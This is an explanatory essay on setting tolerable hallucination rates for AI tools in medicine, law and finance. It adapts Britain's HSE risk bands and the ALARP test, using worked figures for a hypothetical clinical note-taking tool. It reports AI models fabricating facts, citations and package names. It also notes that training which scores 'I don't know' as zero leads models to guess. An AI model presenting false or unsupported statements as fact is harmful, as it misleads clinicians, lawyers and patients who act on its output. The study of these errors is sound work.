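# Setting tolerable fabrication rates for AI in medicine, law and finance

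## What is a fabrication rate, and what does it mean to tolerate one?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and many tools that summarise medical consultations or search case law. They produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. A fabrication is a statement that such a system presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the system's source. The fabrication rate is the share of the system's output that contains fabrications. No deployed system has a rate of zero, so a hospital or bank that uses one has a fabrication rate whether or not anybody there chose it.

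Most research papers call these statements "hallucinations". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation". In the generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), that term covers confidently presented false content, output that departs from the prompt or other input, and statements that contradict the system's earlier statements in the same context. NIST considers "hallucination" and "fabrication" colloquial, and notes that some commenters object to both words because they attribute human traits to software. The objection is reasonable, but "fabrication" is the plainer word for a doctor or a judge, and it need not imply any intention to deceive.

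### False statements, unsupported statements and omissions

Some fabrications are false claims about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) divides such errors into two kinds. A model may contradict an established fact, for instance by naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, or it may invent something that never existed, such as a species of Parisian tiger that died out when the Eiffel Tower was built.

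Other fabrications go wrong against a source document, and these can be true. Suppose a general practitioner records a consultation and an AI tool turns the recording into this (invented) note:

> Woman aged 58 with a dry cough for three weeks. Takes ramipril for high blood pressure. No known drug allergies. Lungs clear on examination. Chest X-ray requested.

Nobody mentioned allergies in the recording, so the third sentence is a fabrication even if the patient has none. A checker might pass it after comparing the note with her full medical history, but would have to fail it after comparing the note with the recording. The recording is the better standard, because the next doctor will read the sentence as a record that somebody asked about allergies. Participants at a February 2025 workshop discussed a related problem, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* from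 the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator. They found "faithfulness hallucinations", which are accurate statements from outside a medical tool's intended scope or training data, especially hard to identify.

Suppose the patient also said that she had once coughed up blood, and the note leaves it out. This is an omission, which occurs when the system drops relevant information or declines to answer a question it could have answered. A count of fabrications would not include it, though most doctors would worry about it more than about the allergies.

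A tool that fabricates less than another can also omit more. The MHRA workshop examined SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from official British guidance and withholds an answer when it finds no relevant text. In 333 tests it produced no major hallucinations, meaning ones that could have affected a clinical decision, but 35 times (10.5%) it wrongly replied that it could not answer. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o, produced six major hallucinations in 80 tests (7.5%) and no omissions. The allergy line in the invented note is also a major fabrication by this definition, since a doctor might prescribe penicillin because of it.

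### The choice of denominator

Suppose the same tool writes four notes a year for each of ten patients, and every note has five sentences. Over the year it fabricates twice, in the notes of two different patients.

| Unit counted | Total | Containing a fabrication | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Note | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Patient | 10 | 2 | 20% |

All three rates are correct. A vendor would be tempted to quote the top line, and a patients' group the bottom one.

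The gap between the rate per sentence and the rate per document widens with length. If each sentence has an independent chance *p* of being a fabrication, a document of *n* sentences contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, the probability is about 5% for a five-sentence note, 18% for the twenty sentences in a patient's notes for the year, and 63% for a hundred-sentence report. Real fabrications tend to cluster, which lowers the rates per document and per patient. If both of the year's fabrications had been in one patient's notes, the rate per patient would have been 10%.

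Published fabrication rates count different things. The news site AIGazine reported that in OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.2 Thinking model, about 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. A widely used summarisation leaderboard divides the number of summaries that contain a hallucination by the total number of summaries, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. Its scores can't be compared directly with the 0.8% figure, which counts individual claims.

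The choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested how often five models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, invent the names of software packages when they write code. These inventions are dangerous because an attacker can register an invented name and wait for programmers to install the package. Across 199,840 answers, the models' rates ran from 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, but from 2.2% to 3.4% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer. Part of the difference arises because it refused, or returned no usable code for, 31.5% of the prompts, and these responses add to the count of answers without adding any package names.

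The most useful unit for setting a tolerable rate is usually the one somebody acts on, such as the patient a doctor treats or the whole brief a lawyer files. The rate also has to cover what reaches that person's decision, which makes it a residual fabrication rate, the rate that remains after all controls, including human review. If a tool fabricates in 5% of notes and doctors correct three out of every five of those notes, the residual rate is 2%. Developers generally publish rates for the model alone, before any human review or other downstream checks.

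### Why models fabricate, and why the rate is not zero

Models fabricate partly for statistical reasons. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a very large body of text. It can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling and arithmetic, but it cannot work out arbitrary facts it has not seen, such as the birthdays of obscure people. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on errors on such arbitrary facts that holds whatever the model's architecture and however clean its data.

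Kalai and colleagues generalised the result using a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used for this by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice its error rate when sorting. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many more are missing from the training text, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

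The bound has limits, because Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that recur in the training text, such as references to books and articles. Invented citations, the best-known kind of fabrication, therefore need another explanation. One possible cause is the later stages of training, when developers tune models towards tests that mostly score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so models score better by guessing.

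None of this explains why a model departs from a document in its prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes that an association that was frequent in the training text can outweigh the evidence in the prompt. The allergy line in the invented note would fit this explanation. "No known drug allergies" follows a list of medicines in many real notes, so it is a likely sentence whether or not anybody in the room said it.

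Fabrication is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound on error rates applies to models fresh from pretraining. But nobody has built a system that answers as wide a range of questions as people want and never fabricates.

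The rate has fallen, though unevenly. AIGazine reported that the share of incorrect claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error, so the results allow a comparison of the two models but don't show the rate in ordinary use, which OpenAI expects to be much lower.

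OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. This benchmark appears to measure misleading claims by the model about its own capabilities, a much narrower category than errors of fact. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed Astra's score from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave barely any detail about the test, not even the number of items in it.

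The best models have made much less progress on software packages. The best model in Churilov's 2026 group invented 3.63% of the package names it mentioned, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. Weaker models have closed most of the gap. Open-source models averaged 21.7% in 2024, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the 2026 group, invented 4.8%. Before waiting for the rate to reach zero in a particular field, it is worth checking whether it is falling there.

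### Tolerable is not the same as acceptable

If some fabrication will remain, users have to decide how much to tolerate. *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take more or less as it is. A tolerable risk is one that they live with for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. They do not regard it as negligible, so they keep it under review and reduce it further if and as they can. HSE also held that the people who bear the risk should make this judgement with the best technical advice available, rather than leave it to experts alone.

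If the invented clinic found its 5% rate acceptable, it could buy the tool and think no more about it. If it found the rate only tolerable, it would need a reason to run the risk, such as the hours the tool saves. It would also have to keep measuring the rate, and adopt a better version or an extra check when one became available at a sensible price.

The principle of ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", sets how far the reduction must go. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would take far too much money, time or trouble for the safety it would add. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes this principle as central to the British system and stresses the presumption that a firm will adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE accepts that harm will sometimes occur even when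 a firm has done everything the law requires, because only stopping the activity would remove the risk entirely.

ALARP is part of a scheme that sorts risks into three regions, which HSE has expressed partly in numbers. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major industrial accident could happen, describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry. The scheme remains in force, and in 2025 HSE was moving it to new web pages without intending to change its principles.

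HSE built all of this for physical dangers such as explosions, falls and asbestos. Applying it to false statements is a proposal, and it may not work. One difficulty is that a fabrication rate doesn't measure risk as HSE defines it. HSE separates a hazard, which is anything that can cause harm, from a risk, which combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Water on a staircase is a hazard, and so is a false line in a medical note. A fabrication rate counts only how often such lines appear. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often somebody acts on a false line and what happens when they do. NIST considers the downstream scale and impact of confabulations difficult to estimate.

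Some people who work with medical AI already support a set limit. Participants in the MHRA workshop suggested that a threshold, such as a percentage hallucination rate, could be fixed before a product is approved and monitored once it is in use. Their report, which is not MHRA policy, uses the term "acceptable" levels. In HSE's usage, that word would allow a manufacturer to meet the threshold without trying to reduce the rate further.

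## How do tolerable-risk bands work, and can they be turned into a fabrication rate?

The tolerable-risk bands came out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, which Sir Frank Layfield ran in the 1980s. In 1986 he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations, and HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Until then the size of industrial risks had been largely a matter for experts, some of whom believed that ordinary people only wanted to hear that there was no risk. Layfield thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion.

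HSE invited comments on the document and published them. A second inquiry, into a new reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, examined the document closely and largely accepted it. HSE issued a revised version in 1992, and by then was also using the approach for other major industrial hazards. In 2001 HSE set out the approach for the full range of risks under the Health and Safety at Work Act.

### The bands and their numbers

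HSE found fault with each of the obvious single rules for judging every risk. A maximum risk that nobody may exceed protects everyone equally, but it tends to be based on worst cases and can cost a great deal for little extra safety. Comparing the cost of each precaution with its benefit doesn't limit the risk to any one person, so a large benefit to many people could justify almost any risk to a few. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

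The bands combine these rules. Above a ceiling, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, with rare exceptions. Below the ceiling, the precautions a firm must take depend mainly on how their costs compare with their benefits, with established good practice as the minimum throughout. In the lowest band, HSE does not usually ask for more unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable, in which case the firm must take it.

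HSE has put numbers on the boundaries only for risks of death. The comparisons in the right-hand column are HSE's own, from 1992.

| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | Comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | High-risk jobs in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | Traffic accidents |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this | Gas fires and explosions at home |

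The limit for the public is stricter because other people impose the risk on them, and people accept much less risk when they haven't chosen it. HSE compared the smallest figure, one in a million, to the chance of picking a specific grain from a pound of sugar.

None of these numbers is law. HSE calls them guidelines to interpret with common sense. The legal duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, treats that phrase as the same test as ALARP. ONR's guidance to inspectors notes that a court may have the final word on whether a firm has passed the test. A firm could therefore run a risk far below 1 in 10,000 and still break the law by omitting a cheap precaution.

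The upper limits rarely affect decisions in practice. In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming and related work, 1 in 21,438 in construction and about 1 in 389,000 in services, so even the farming rate was about one-thirteenth of the limit for workers. HSE based the limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and considers that public concern often matters far more than the numbers in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

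The 2001 numbers still apply. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, kept them and announced an expert panel on how the nuclear industry applies the framework. The panel was barred from considering changes to the framework or its numerical boundaries. It was due to report by June on questions including whether ONR should presume that a broadly acceptable risk is already ALARP, which would relieve firms of much of their remaining duty in the bottom region. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported a Centre for British Progress analysis that found the clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

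HSE wrote the framework to explain its own decisions, not as guidance for firms. It welcomes others using the approach if they allow for their different context. HSE says that health and safety law already covers AI that affects safety at work, and that benchmarks for these uses are still developing. A hospital that used the bands to judge a note-taking tool would be going further than HSE has.

### Individual and societal risk

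The limits in the table are for individual risk, the chance that a hazard kills a particular person within a year. Regulators normally calculate it for a hypothetical person. At a nuclear site, ONR might consider someone who lives on the boundary and whose habits expose them to the most radiation.

Societal risk concerns the harm to many people from a single hazard. HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where a group of industrial installations stood close to a large population. Parliament discussed the risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.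 ONR's target for nuclear accidents concerns 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual, and ONR counts evacuations and food bans among the wider concerns.

### From a risk of death to a fabrication rate

The bands are defined by the risk to a person over a year, whereas a fabrication rate measures a tool's output. Nuclear regulators make a similar conversion, from tolerable risk to radiation dose, by assuming that the risk to health rises in proportion to the dose. Their target for the public is 0.02 millisieverts a year from nuclear sites, compared with an average dose of 2.6 from all sources. The UK government considers the target overly conservative and blames it for safety upgrades that bring no health benefit. Even a conversion based on a well-respected framework and a standard scientific model can therefore produce a disputed number.

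For fabrications, the conversion has to follow an error from the tool to the person it harms:

*yearly risk to a person = outputs per person × fabrication rate × share missed × chance that a missed one causes harm*

In symbols, *R* = *n* × *f* × (1 − *c*) × *h*, where *f* is the fabrication rate before review and *c* is the catch rate. The residual fabrication rate is *f* × (1 − *c*).

A hypothetical note-taking tool writes 1 million notes a year, five for each of 200,000 patients. The example assumes that 1% of the notes contain a major fabrication, that one in 1,000 of the flawed notes that doctors miss leads to serious harm, and that a tenth of these harms are fatal. The table shows the resulting harms and deaths under two assumptions about the doctors.

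| | Doctors catch 90% | Doctors catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a major fabrication | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed by doctors | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Serious harms a year | 1 | 5 |
| Deaths a year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A patient's yearly risk of death | 5 in 10 million | 2.5 in a million |
| Band | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable if ALARP |

The model is the same in both columns. The tool would fall in the bottom band at a hospital whose doctors check notes carefully, and in the middle band at one whose doctors sign them between appointments. A vendor who knows only the model's fabrication rate therefore cannot know which band the tool belongs in. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, the fabrication rate would have to fall from 1% of notes to 0.2% to keep the risk the same.

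The number of notes is easy to count, but the other factors are estimates, and errors in them multiply. If the fabrication rate, the share missed, the chance of serious harm and the share of fatal harms were each three times as high as assumed, the risk in the first column would be 81 times as high, or about 4 in 100,000. That is below the public limit but too high to be broadly acceptable.

Multiplying averages also assumes that doctors catch dangerous fabrications as often as harmless ones, which may not be true. A doctor could spot every absurd dose and still miss a fabricated "no known drug allergies", because that line looks normal in a patient's notes. If doctors caught 90% of major fabrications overall but only half of those that would otherwise harm a patient, the real risk would be the figure in the second column.

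The formula works even less well when someone is trying to cause the harm. ONR does not apply its risk framework to security because an "intelligent adversary" plans deliberately, which makes the risk hard to estimate numerically. The invented software packages that Churilov counted are an example. As attackers register more of the invented names, each fabrication becomes more likely to do damage, even though the fabrication rate stays the same.

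### Solving for the rate

Rearranged, the formula gives a tolerable fabrication rate equal to the risk limit divided by the product of the number of outputs per person, the share of fabrications missed, and the chance that a missed fabrication kills, which for this tool is 1 in 10,000.

| Catch rate | Broadly acceptable up to | Unacceptable above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% of notes | No possible rate |
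| 50% | 0.4% of notes | 40% of notes |
| No review | 0.2% of notes | 20% of notes |

In the first row, the public limit of 1 in 10,000 converts to a fabrication rate of 200%. The tool could put a major fabrication in every note and the average patient's risk of death would still be only half the limit. With weaker review, the limit converts to a rate of 40%, but a hospital would have stopped using the tool long before it reached that rate.

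The lower boundary gives more sensible figures, but it cannot serve as a maximum because a tool above it is still tolerable if its risk is ALARP. It can still indicate how much effort to spend looking for further improvements.

For the average patient, the bands for death do not set a fabrication rate. The upper limit was rarely the deciding factor in farming or construction either, but it is even less likely to be in medicine, because most of the harm a false line in a medical note can do is far less serious than death.

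### Where the risk falls unevenly

The hospital equivalent of the person on the boundary of the nuclear site is the patient with the greatest exposure, and a hospital should perhaps consider her risk rather than the average patient's. She might have several chronic illnesses and generate 50 notes a year, and a missed fabrication might be ten times as likely to cause her serious harm because she takes many drugs that interact. With the same tool and a 90% catch rate, her yearly risk of death would be 1 in 20,000. At a 50% catch rate, it would be 1 in 4,000, which is over the public limit.

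For this patient, the limit does give a usable rate of 2% of notes at the higher catch rate and 0.4% at the lower. But the result depends heavily on how she is described. A hypothetical patient with enough notes and enough frailty could make any tool unacceptable, and HSE warns that decisions based on unrealistic worst cases systematically overestimate risks. It is more sensible to use a group of the hospital's actual patients, such as those on dialysis, and measure the fabrication rate in their notes.

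An average can also hide differences in how accurate the tool is for different patients. Suppose the speech recognition handles the accents of a tenth of patients poorly, so that 5.5% of their notes contain a major fabrication, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. The overall rate is still 1%. At a 90% catch rate, the yearly risk of death is 2.75 in a million for the smaller group, which is in the tolerable band, and 0.25 in a million for the rest, which is well below it.

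HSE faced a similar problem with domestic gas in the late 1990s. The yearly risk of death from gas, averaged over the whole population, was 1 in 1,510,000, below the broadly acceptable line. But some landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE gave public concern about this more weight than the average, and responded with enforcement and publicity about annual checks. A health regulator could take the same view of a tool whose errors fall mainly on patients with strong accents, whatever its overall error rate.

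The people who bear the risk are also not always the ones who benefit. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people nearby but also benefits people further away. With a note-taking tool, the doctor spends less time typing, while the patient bears the risk of a false line in the notes. Patients also benefit if the doctor uses the saved time to see more of them, but a hospital should check that this happens before counting it as a benefit to patients.

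### Limits on the rate itself

One way round the problem is to set a limit directly, without deriving it from a tolerable risk of death. HSE did this with hazardous chemicals. For most of them, the data were too poor to estimate the probability of cancer, asthma or dermatitis from a given exposure over the years, so HSE set limits on the exposure itself.

Two types of exposure limit were in force in 2001. Where a substance had serious effects and no identifiable safe level, HSE normally set a "maximum exposure limit" at the level employers could reasonably achieve in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. Employers had to stay below this limit and then reduce exposure further, as far as was reasonably practicable. The limit was in effect the boundary between the unacceptable and tolerable regions. Where the evidence pointed to a safe level that good practice could meet, HSE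 set an "occupational exposure standard" close to or inside the broadly acceptable region. Neither type of limit was expressed as a probability of harm.

This seems a better model for fabrications than the limits on death. Few hospitals know how often a missed fabrication injures a patient, just as few factories knew how many cases of asthma a given exposure would cause. A regulator could still set a maximum rate of, say, 1% of notes with a major fabrication, based on what good tools achieve in the most difficult clinics, and require hospitals to go lower where they reasonably can. But such a limit would be based on what is achievable, which may not be safe. It would also go out of date quickly, because models change much faster than chemical plants.

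### Severity classes

Another fix is to keep the probabilities but add bands for harms other than death. Safety managers often put these in a matrix, with severity down the side and frequency along the top. The version below is invented. Its first row applies HSE's public limits for death to lasting injury as well, and the other two rows have no official source.

| Harm to a patient | More than 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Less than 1 in a million |
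|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or lasting injury | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Tolerable if ALARP | Broadly acceptable |
| Temporary harm | Unacceptable | Tolerable if ALARP | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable |
| Inconvenience | Tolerable if ALARP | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable |

Suppose one in 20 of the fabrications the doctors miss causes temporary harm, such as a week on the wrong drug. If the doctors catch 90% of fabrications, the average patient's chance each year is 1 in 4,000 for temporary harm and 1 in 200,000 for serious harm. Both risks are tolerable if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If the doctors catch 50%, the chance of temporary harm rises to 1 in 800, which is unacceptable.

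The matrix therefore produces a maximum fabrication rate, which the death limit did not. Temporary harm reaches its limit when 4% of notes contain a fabrication if review is good, or 0.8% if review is poor. The milder harm sets the maximum because it is much more common. But if the limit for temporary harm had been 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, both rates would have been ten times as high, and HSE's framework gives no reason to choose one limit over the other.

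Matrices can hide a large change in risk because their cells are wide. Serious harm is five times as frequent at the lower catch rate, yet it stays in the same cell. The result also depends on how the hospital classifies harms. If it split "temporary harm" into drug errors and unnecessary tests, and each made up half the total, each would have a frequency of 1 in 1,600 and the unacceptable result would disappear, although no patient would be safer. To prevent this, the hospital or its regulator has to set the classes before anyone measures the tool.

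### Societal totals

Individual risk also doesn't depend on how many people use a tool. If the same note-taking tool spread to a country of 60 million people, it would write 300 million notes a year. With a 90% catch rate, each patient's risk of death would still be 5 in 10 million, which is broadly acceptable, but the tool would cause 300 serious harms a year, 30 of them fatal. With a 50% catch rate, there would be 150 deaths a year.

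HSE's criterion of 50 deaths applies to a single event, so it does not cover these deaths, which would happen one at a time in different towns. An update that caused the model to confuse two drugs with similar names could come closer to a single event, because the model could make the same mistake in thousands of clinics on the same morning. For ordinary errors, however, a regulator would need another measure. HSE does recognise that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society will not accept.

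The simplest such measure is a cap on the yearly total. If the cap were 100 serious harms, the national tool would have to reduce its fabrication rate from 1% to about 0.33%, or better review would have to reduce harm by the same amount. A cap on each product would be easy to evade, since three vendors with 100 million notes each could all keep the 1% rate. The cap would have to cover every tool that does the same job, and somebody would have to collect the figures from all of them. It would also be fair to compare the total with the harm from mistakes in notes that doctors write unaided.

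### Loss of liberty or money

In law and finance, the usual harms are not physical. HSE considers that its framework can in principle apply to any hazard, but its numbers do not cover harms such as being wrongly jailed overnight or losing a deposit.

The formula carries over to liberty with some changes. Risk per hearing is a better measure than yearly risk per person, because most people never appear in a criminal court and an average over the population would make almost any error look negligible. Suppose a regulator decided that a fabrication should add a night in custody in no more than 1 in 100,000 hearings. If a tool writes one document per hearing, lawyers and judges catch 90% of its major fabrications, and one in 100 of the rest leads to an extra night in custody, then at most 1% of documents can contain a major fabrication. These figures are invented, but a court service could try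 to estimate each one.

Finance differs because losses vary enormously in size, and the same loss can be trivial for one customer and a month's rent for another. A band might therefore limit the share of customers who lose more than a week's income in a year. A bank can also reduce the harm by finding its errors and refunding customers promptly, which could justify a looser limit than for harms that can't be reversed, such as a night in custody.

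Separate bands for death, injury, liberty and money avoid the need to weigh these harms against one another, but each limit must then be argued for separately. The single scale that some people would prefer would require agreed weights. HSE found no generally agreed weights even for comparing one death with another, such as a child's with an elderly person's, or a death from cancer with one from a less dreaded cause.

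## When is a further reduction in fabrications too expensive to require?

A tool in the tolerable band can stay in use only while its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, so somebody has to decide when the next safety measure is too burdensome to require. The usual British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when a mine roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner can leave out a measure only after showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

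This is stricter than the ordinary cost-benefit rule, under which a firm adopts a measure only if it is worth more than it costs. Under *Edwards*, a firm may have to pay for a measure that costs more than it is worth, and it bears the burden of proof. HSE gives two examples that are easier than most real decisions. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

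### Good practice comes first

Firms rarely need to do a full calculation. HSE usually expects them to follow relevant good practice, meaning the established controls for the hazard. Cost-benefit analysis is for cases where good practice does not exist, is out of date or may not fit. Even then, HSE does not accept it as the only argument, and a firm cannot use it to justify falling below an existing standard.

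For a note-taking tool, the obvious candidate for good practice is having a doctor read and sign every note. If this counted as good practice, a hospital could not drop it merely because it calculated that the doctors' time cost more than the harm they prevented. But good practice does not mean best practice. HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a higher standard just because a few employers have adopted it, so if one teaching hospital paid for two readers, other hospitals would not have to do the same.

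Good practice has no legal force of its own. ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, describes it as a concept of regulatory policy, and firms may choose another method that satisfies the legal duty. ONR also considers it less helpful in novel situations, where it is usually only a starting point. For a new technology, HSE advises following whatever good practice exists, looking for other measures that would reduce the risk, and adopting them unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction. Common sense is often enough to judge this without figures, for example when a measure is very expensive and would barely reduce the risk.

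When a firm does need figures, it can count the price of the measure, installation, staff training and lost profit as costs. Whether it can afford the measure is irrelevant. ONR warns inspectors to watch for inflated costs. If a power station was going to shut down for maintenance anyway, the firm can count only the extra days of shutdown. It also has to subtract any savings, so if a check spared doctors from correcting errors by hand, the firm would deduct the cost of that work from the cost of the check.

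### How much disproportion is gross?

Neither the courts nor HSE has set a numerical threshold for "gross" disproportion. HSE judges each case separately, and expects a firm to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is higher. The ratio above which a measure counts as grossly disproportionate is called the disproportion factor. The best-known rules of thumb for it come from the Sizewell B inquiry, where John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested the following values.

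| People at risk | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|
| Workers | Up to 3 |
| The public, when the risk is low | About 2 |
| The public, when the risk is high | About 10 |

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of major industrial hazards, gives similar figures. The factor is at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region. It is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, near the broadly acceptable region, because the estimates are so uncertain that a ratio of 2 may not really differ from a ratio of 1. Inspectors use their judgement between the two boundaries.

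### Two measures for the note-taking tool

The hypothetical note-taking tool causes one serious harm a year across 1 million notes when doctors catch 90% of its major fabrications. The calculation below assumes that preventing a serious harm is worth £200,000. Deaths account for half of that £200,000 if preventing a death is worth about £1 million, as in HSE's guidance on major hazards, because a tenth of the serious harms are fatal.

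The hospital is considering two extra controls. One is an automatic check, in which another model compares each note with the recording before the doctor sees it. It removes 55% of the fabrications, a figure taken from a trial by TORTUS, which makes such tools. The other is a second human reader, who costs £3 a note and, on the most generous assumption, catches everything the doctor misses.

| | Automatic check | Second reader |
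|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | £10,000 | £3,000,000 |
| Serious harms prevented a year | 0.55 | 1 at most |
| Value of the harm prevented | £110,000 | £200,000 at most |
| Cost divided by benefit | 0.09 | 15 or more |

The hospital must adopt the automatic check, which even an ordinary cost-benefit rule would justify. It can refuse the second reader, because its ratio of 15 exceeds even the highest of the usual factors.

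The doctor's own reading also costs £3 a note, but it cuts the serious harms caused by the tool from ten a year to one. It therefore prevents £1.8 million of harm for £3 million. The cost is 1.7 times the benefit, which a hospital could not safely call grossly disproportionate.

If the doctors catch only 50% of the fabrications, the tool causes five serious harms a year. A perfect second reader would then prevent £1 million of harm, and the ratio of cost to benefit would fall to 3. The hospital could still refuse to hire the reader if the factor were 2, but not if it were 10. The average patient's yearly risk of death is 2.5 in a million, close to the bottom of the tolerable band, which favours a factor near 2. A regulator could reply that hospital patients are vulnerable, which HSE's guidance on major hazards treats as a possible reason to give the consequences more weight. There may also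 be cheaper ways to deal with inattentive doctors than hiring a second reader.

Even if a second reader for all notes is too expensive to require, some notes may still need one, because ONR expects firms to consider partial measures when a full one is too expensive. For the frail patient with 50 notes a year, whom a missed fabrication is ten times as likely to harm, a second reading of a note costs £3 and prevents £2 of harm on average, compared with 20p for an ordinary note. The cost is therefore 1.5 times the benefit. Her yearly risk of death is 1 in 20,000, half the limit for the public, so the hospital could refuse only if the cost were well over twice the benefit. It would have to pay for second readings of notes like hers while refusing them for most other patients.

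The order in which the hospital considers its options also matters. Once running, the automatic check leaves only 0.45 serious harms a year for a second reader to prevent, so the ratio for all notes rises from 15 to 33. With inattentive doctors, it rises from 3 to nearly 7. HSE expects inspectors to compare every option and combination of options with the same starting point. It also does not accept a cheaper, less protective option when a better one is reasonably practicable. A vendor should not be able to install a weak check and then argue that too little risk remains to justify a strong one. An economist might object that the hospital would be paying to prevent harm that the automatic check already prevents.

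A small clinic can reach a different answer from a large hospital, even though ability to pay is irrelevant. If a clinic writes 10,000 notes a year and also has to pay £10,000 for the automatic check, the benefit is £1,100 and the cost-to-benefit ratio is 9. The clinic could probably refuse. If the vendor paid £10,000 once to protect a hundred such clinics, the ratio would again be 0.09. The answer therefore depends on who holds the duty. Under the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), guidance for the nuclear industry, only the risk and sacrifice of the duty-holder's own business count towards ALARP. A regulator that placed the duty on vendors could require checks that no single clinic would have to buy.

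### Testing the assumptions

HSE expects a firm to vary the assumptions in its calculation, particularly when the firm wants to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. In major-hazard work, the estimated frequency of an accident can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The assumption that one missed fabrication in 1,000 causes serious harm is probably no more reliable. The table shows the ratio of cost to benefit when each assumption is changed on its own.

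| Changed assumption | Automatic check | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 15 |
| Doctors catch 50% of fabrications | 0.02 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 missed fabrications causes serious harm | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 missed fabrications causes serious harm | 0.9 | 150 |
| A serious harm is worth £1 million | 0.02 | 3 |
| A serious harm is worth £50,000 | 0.4 | 60 |

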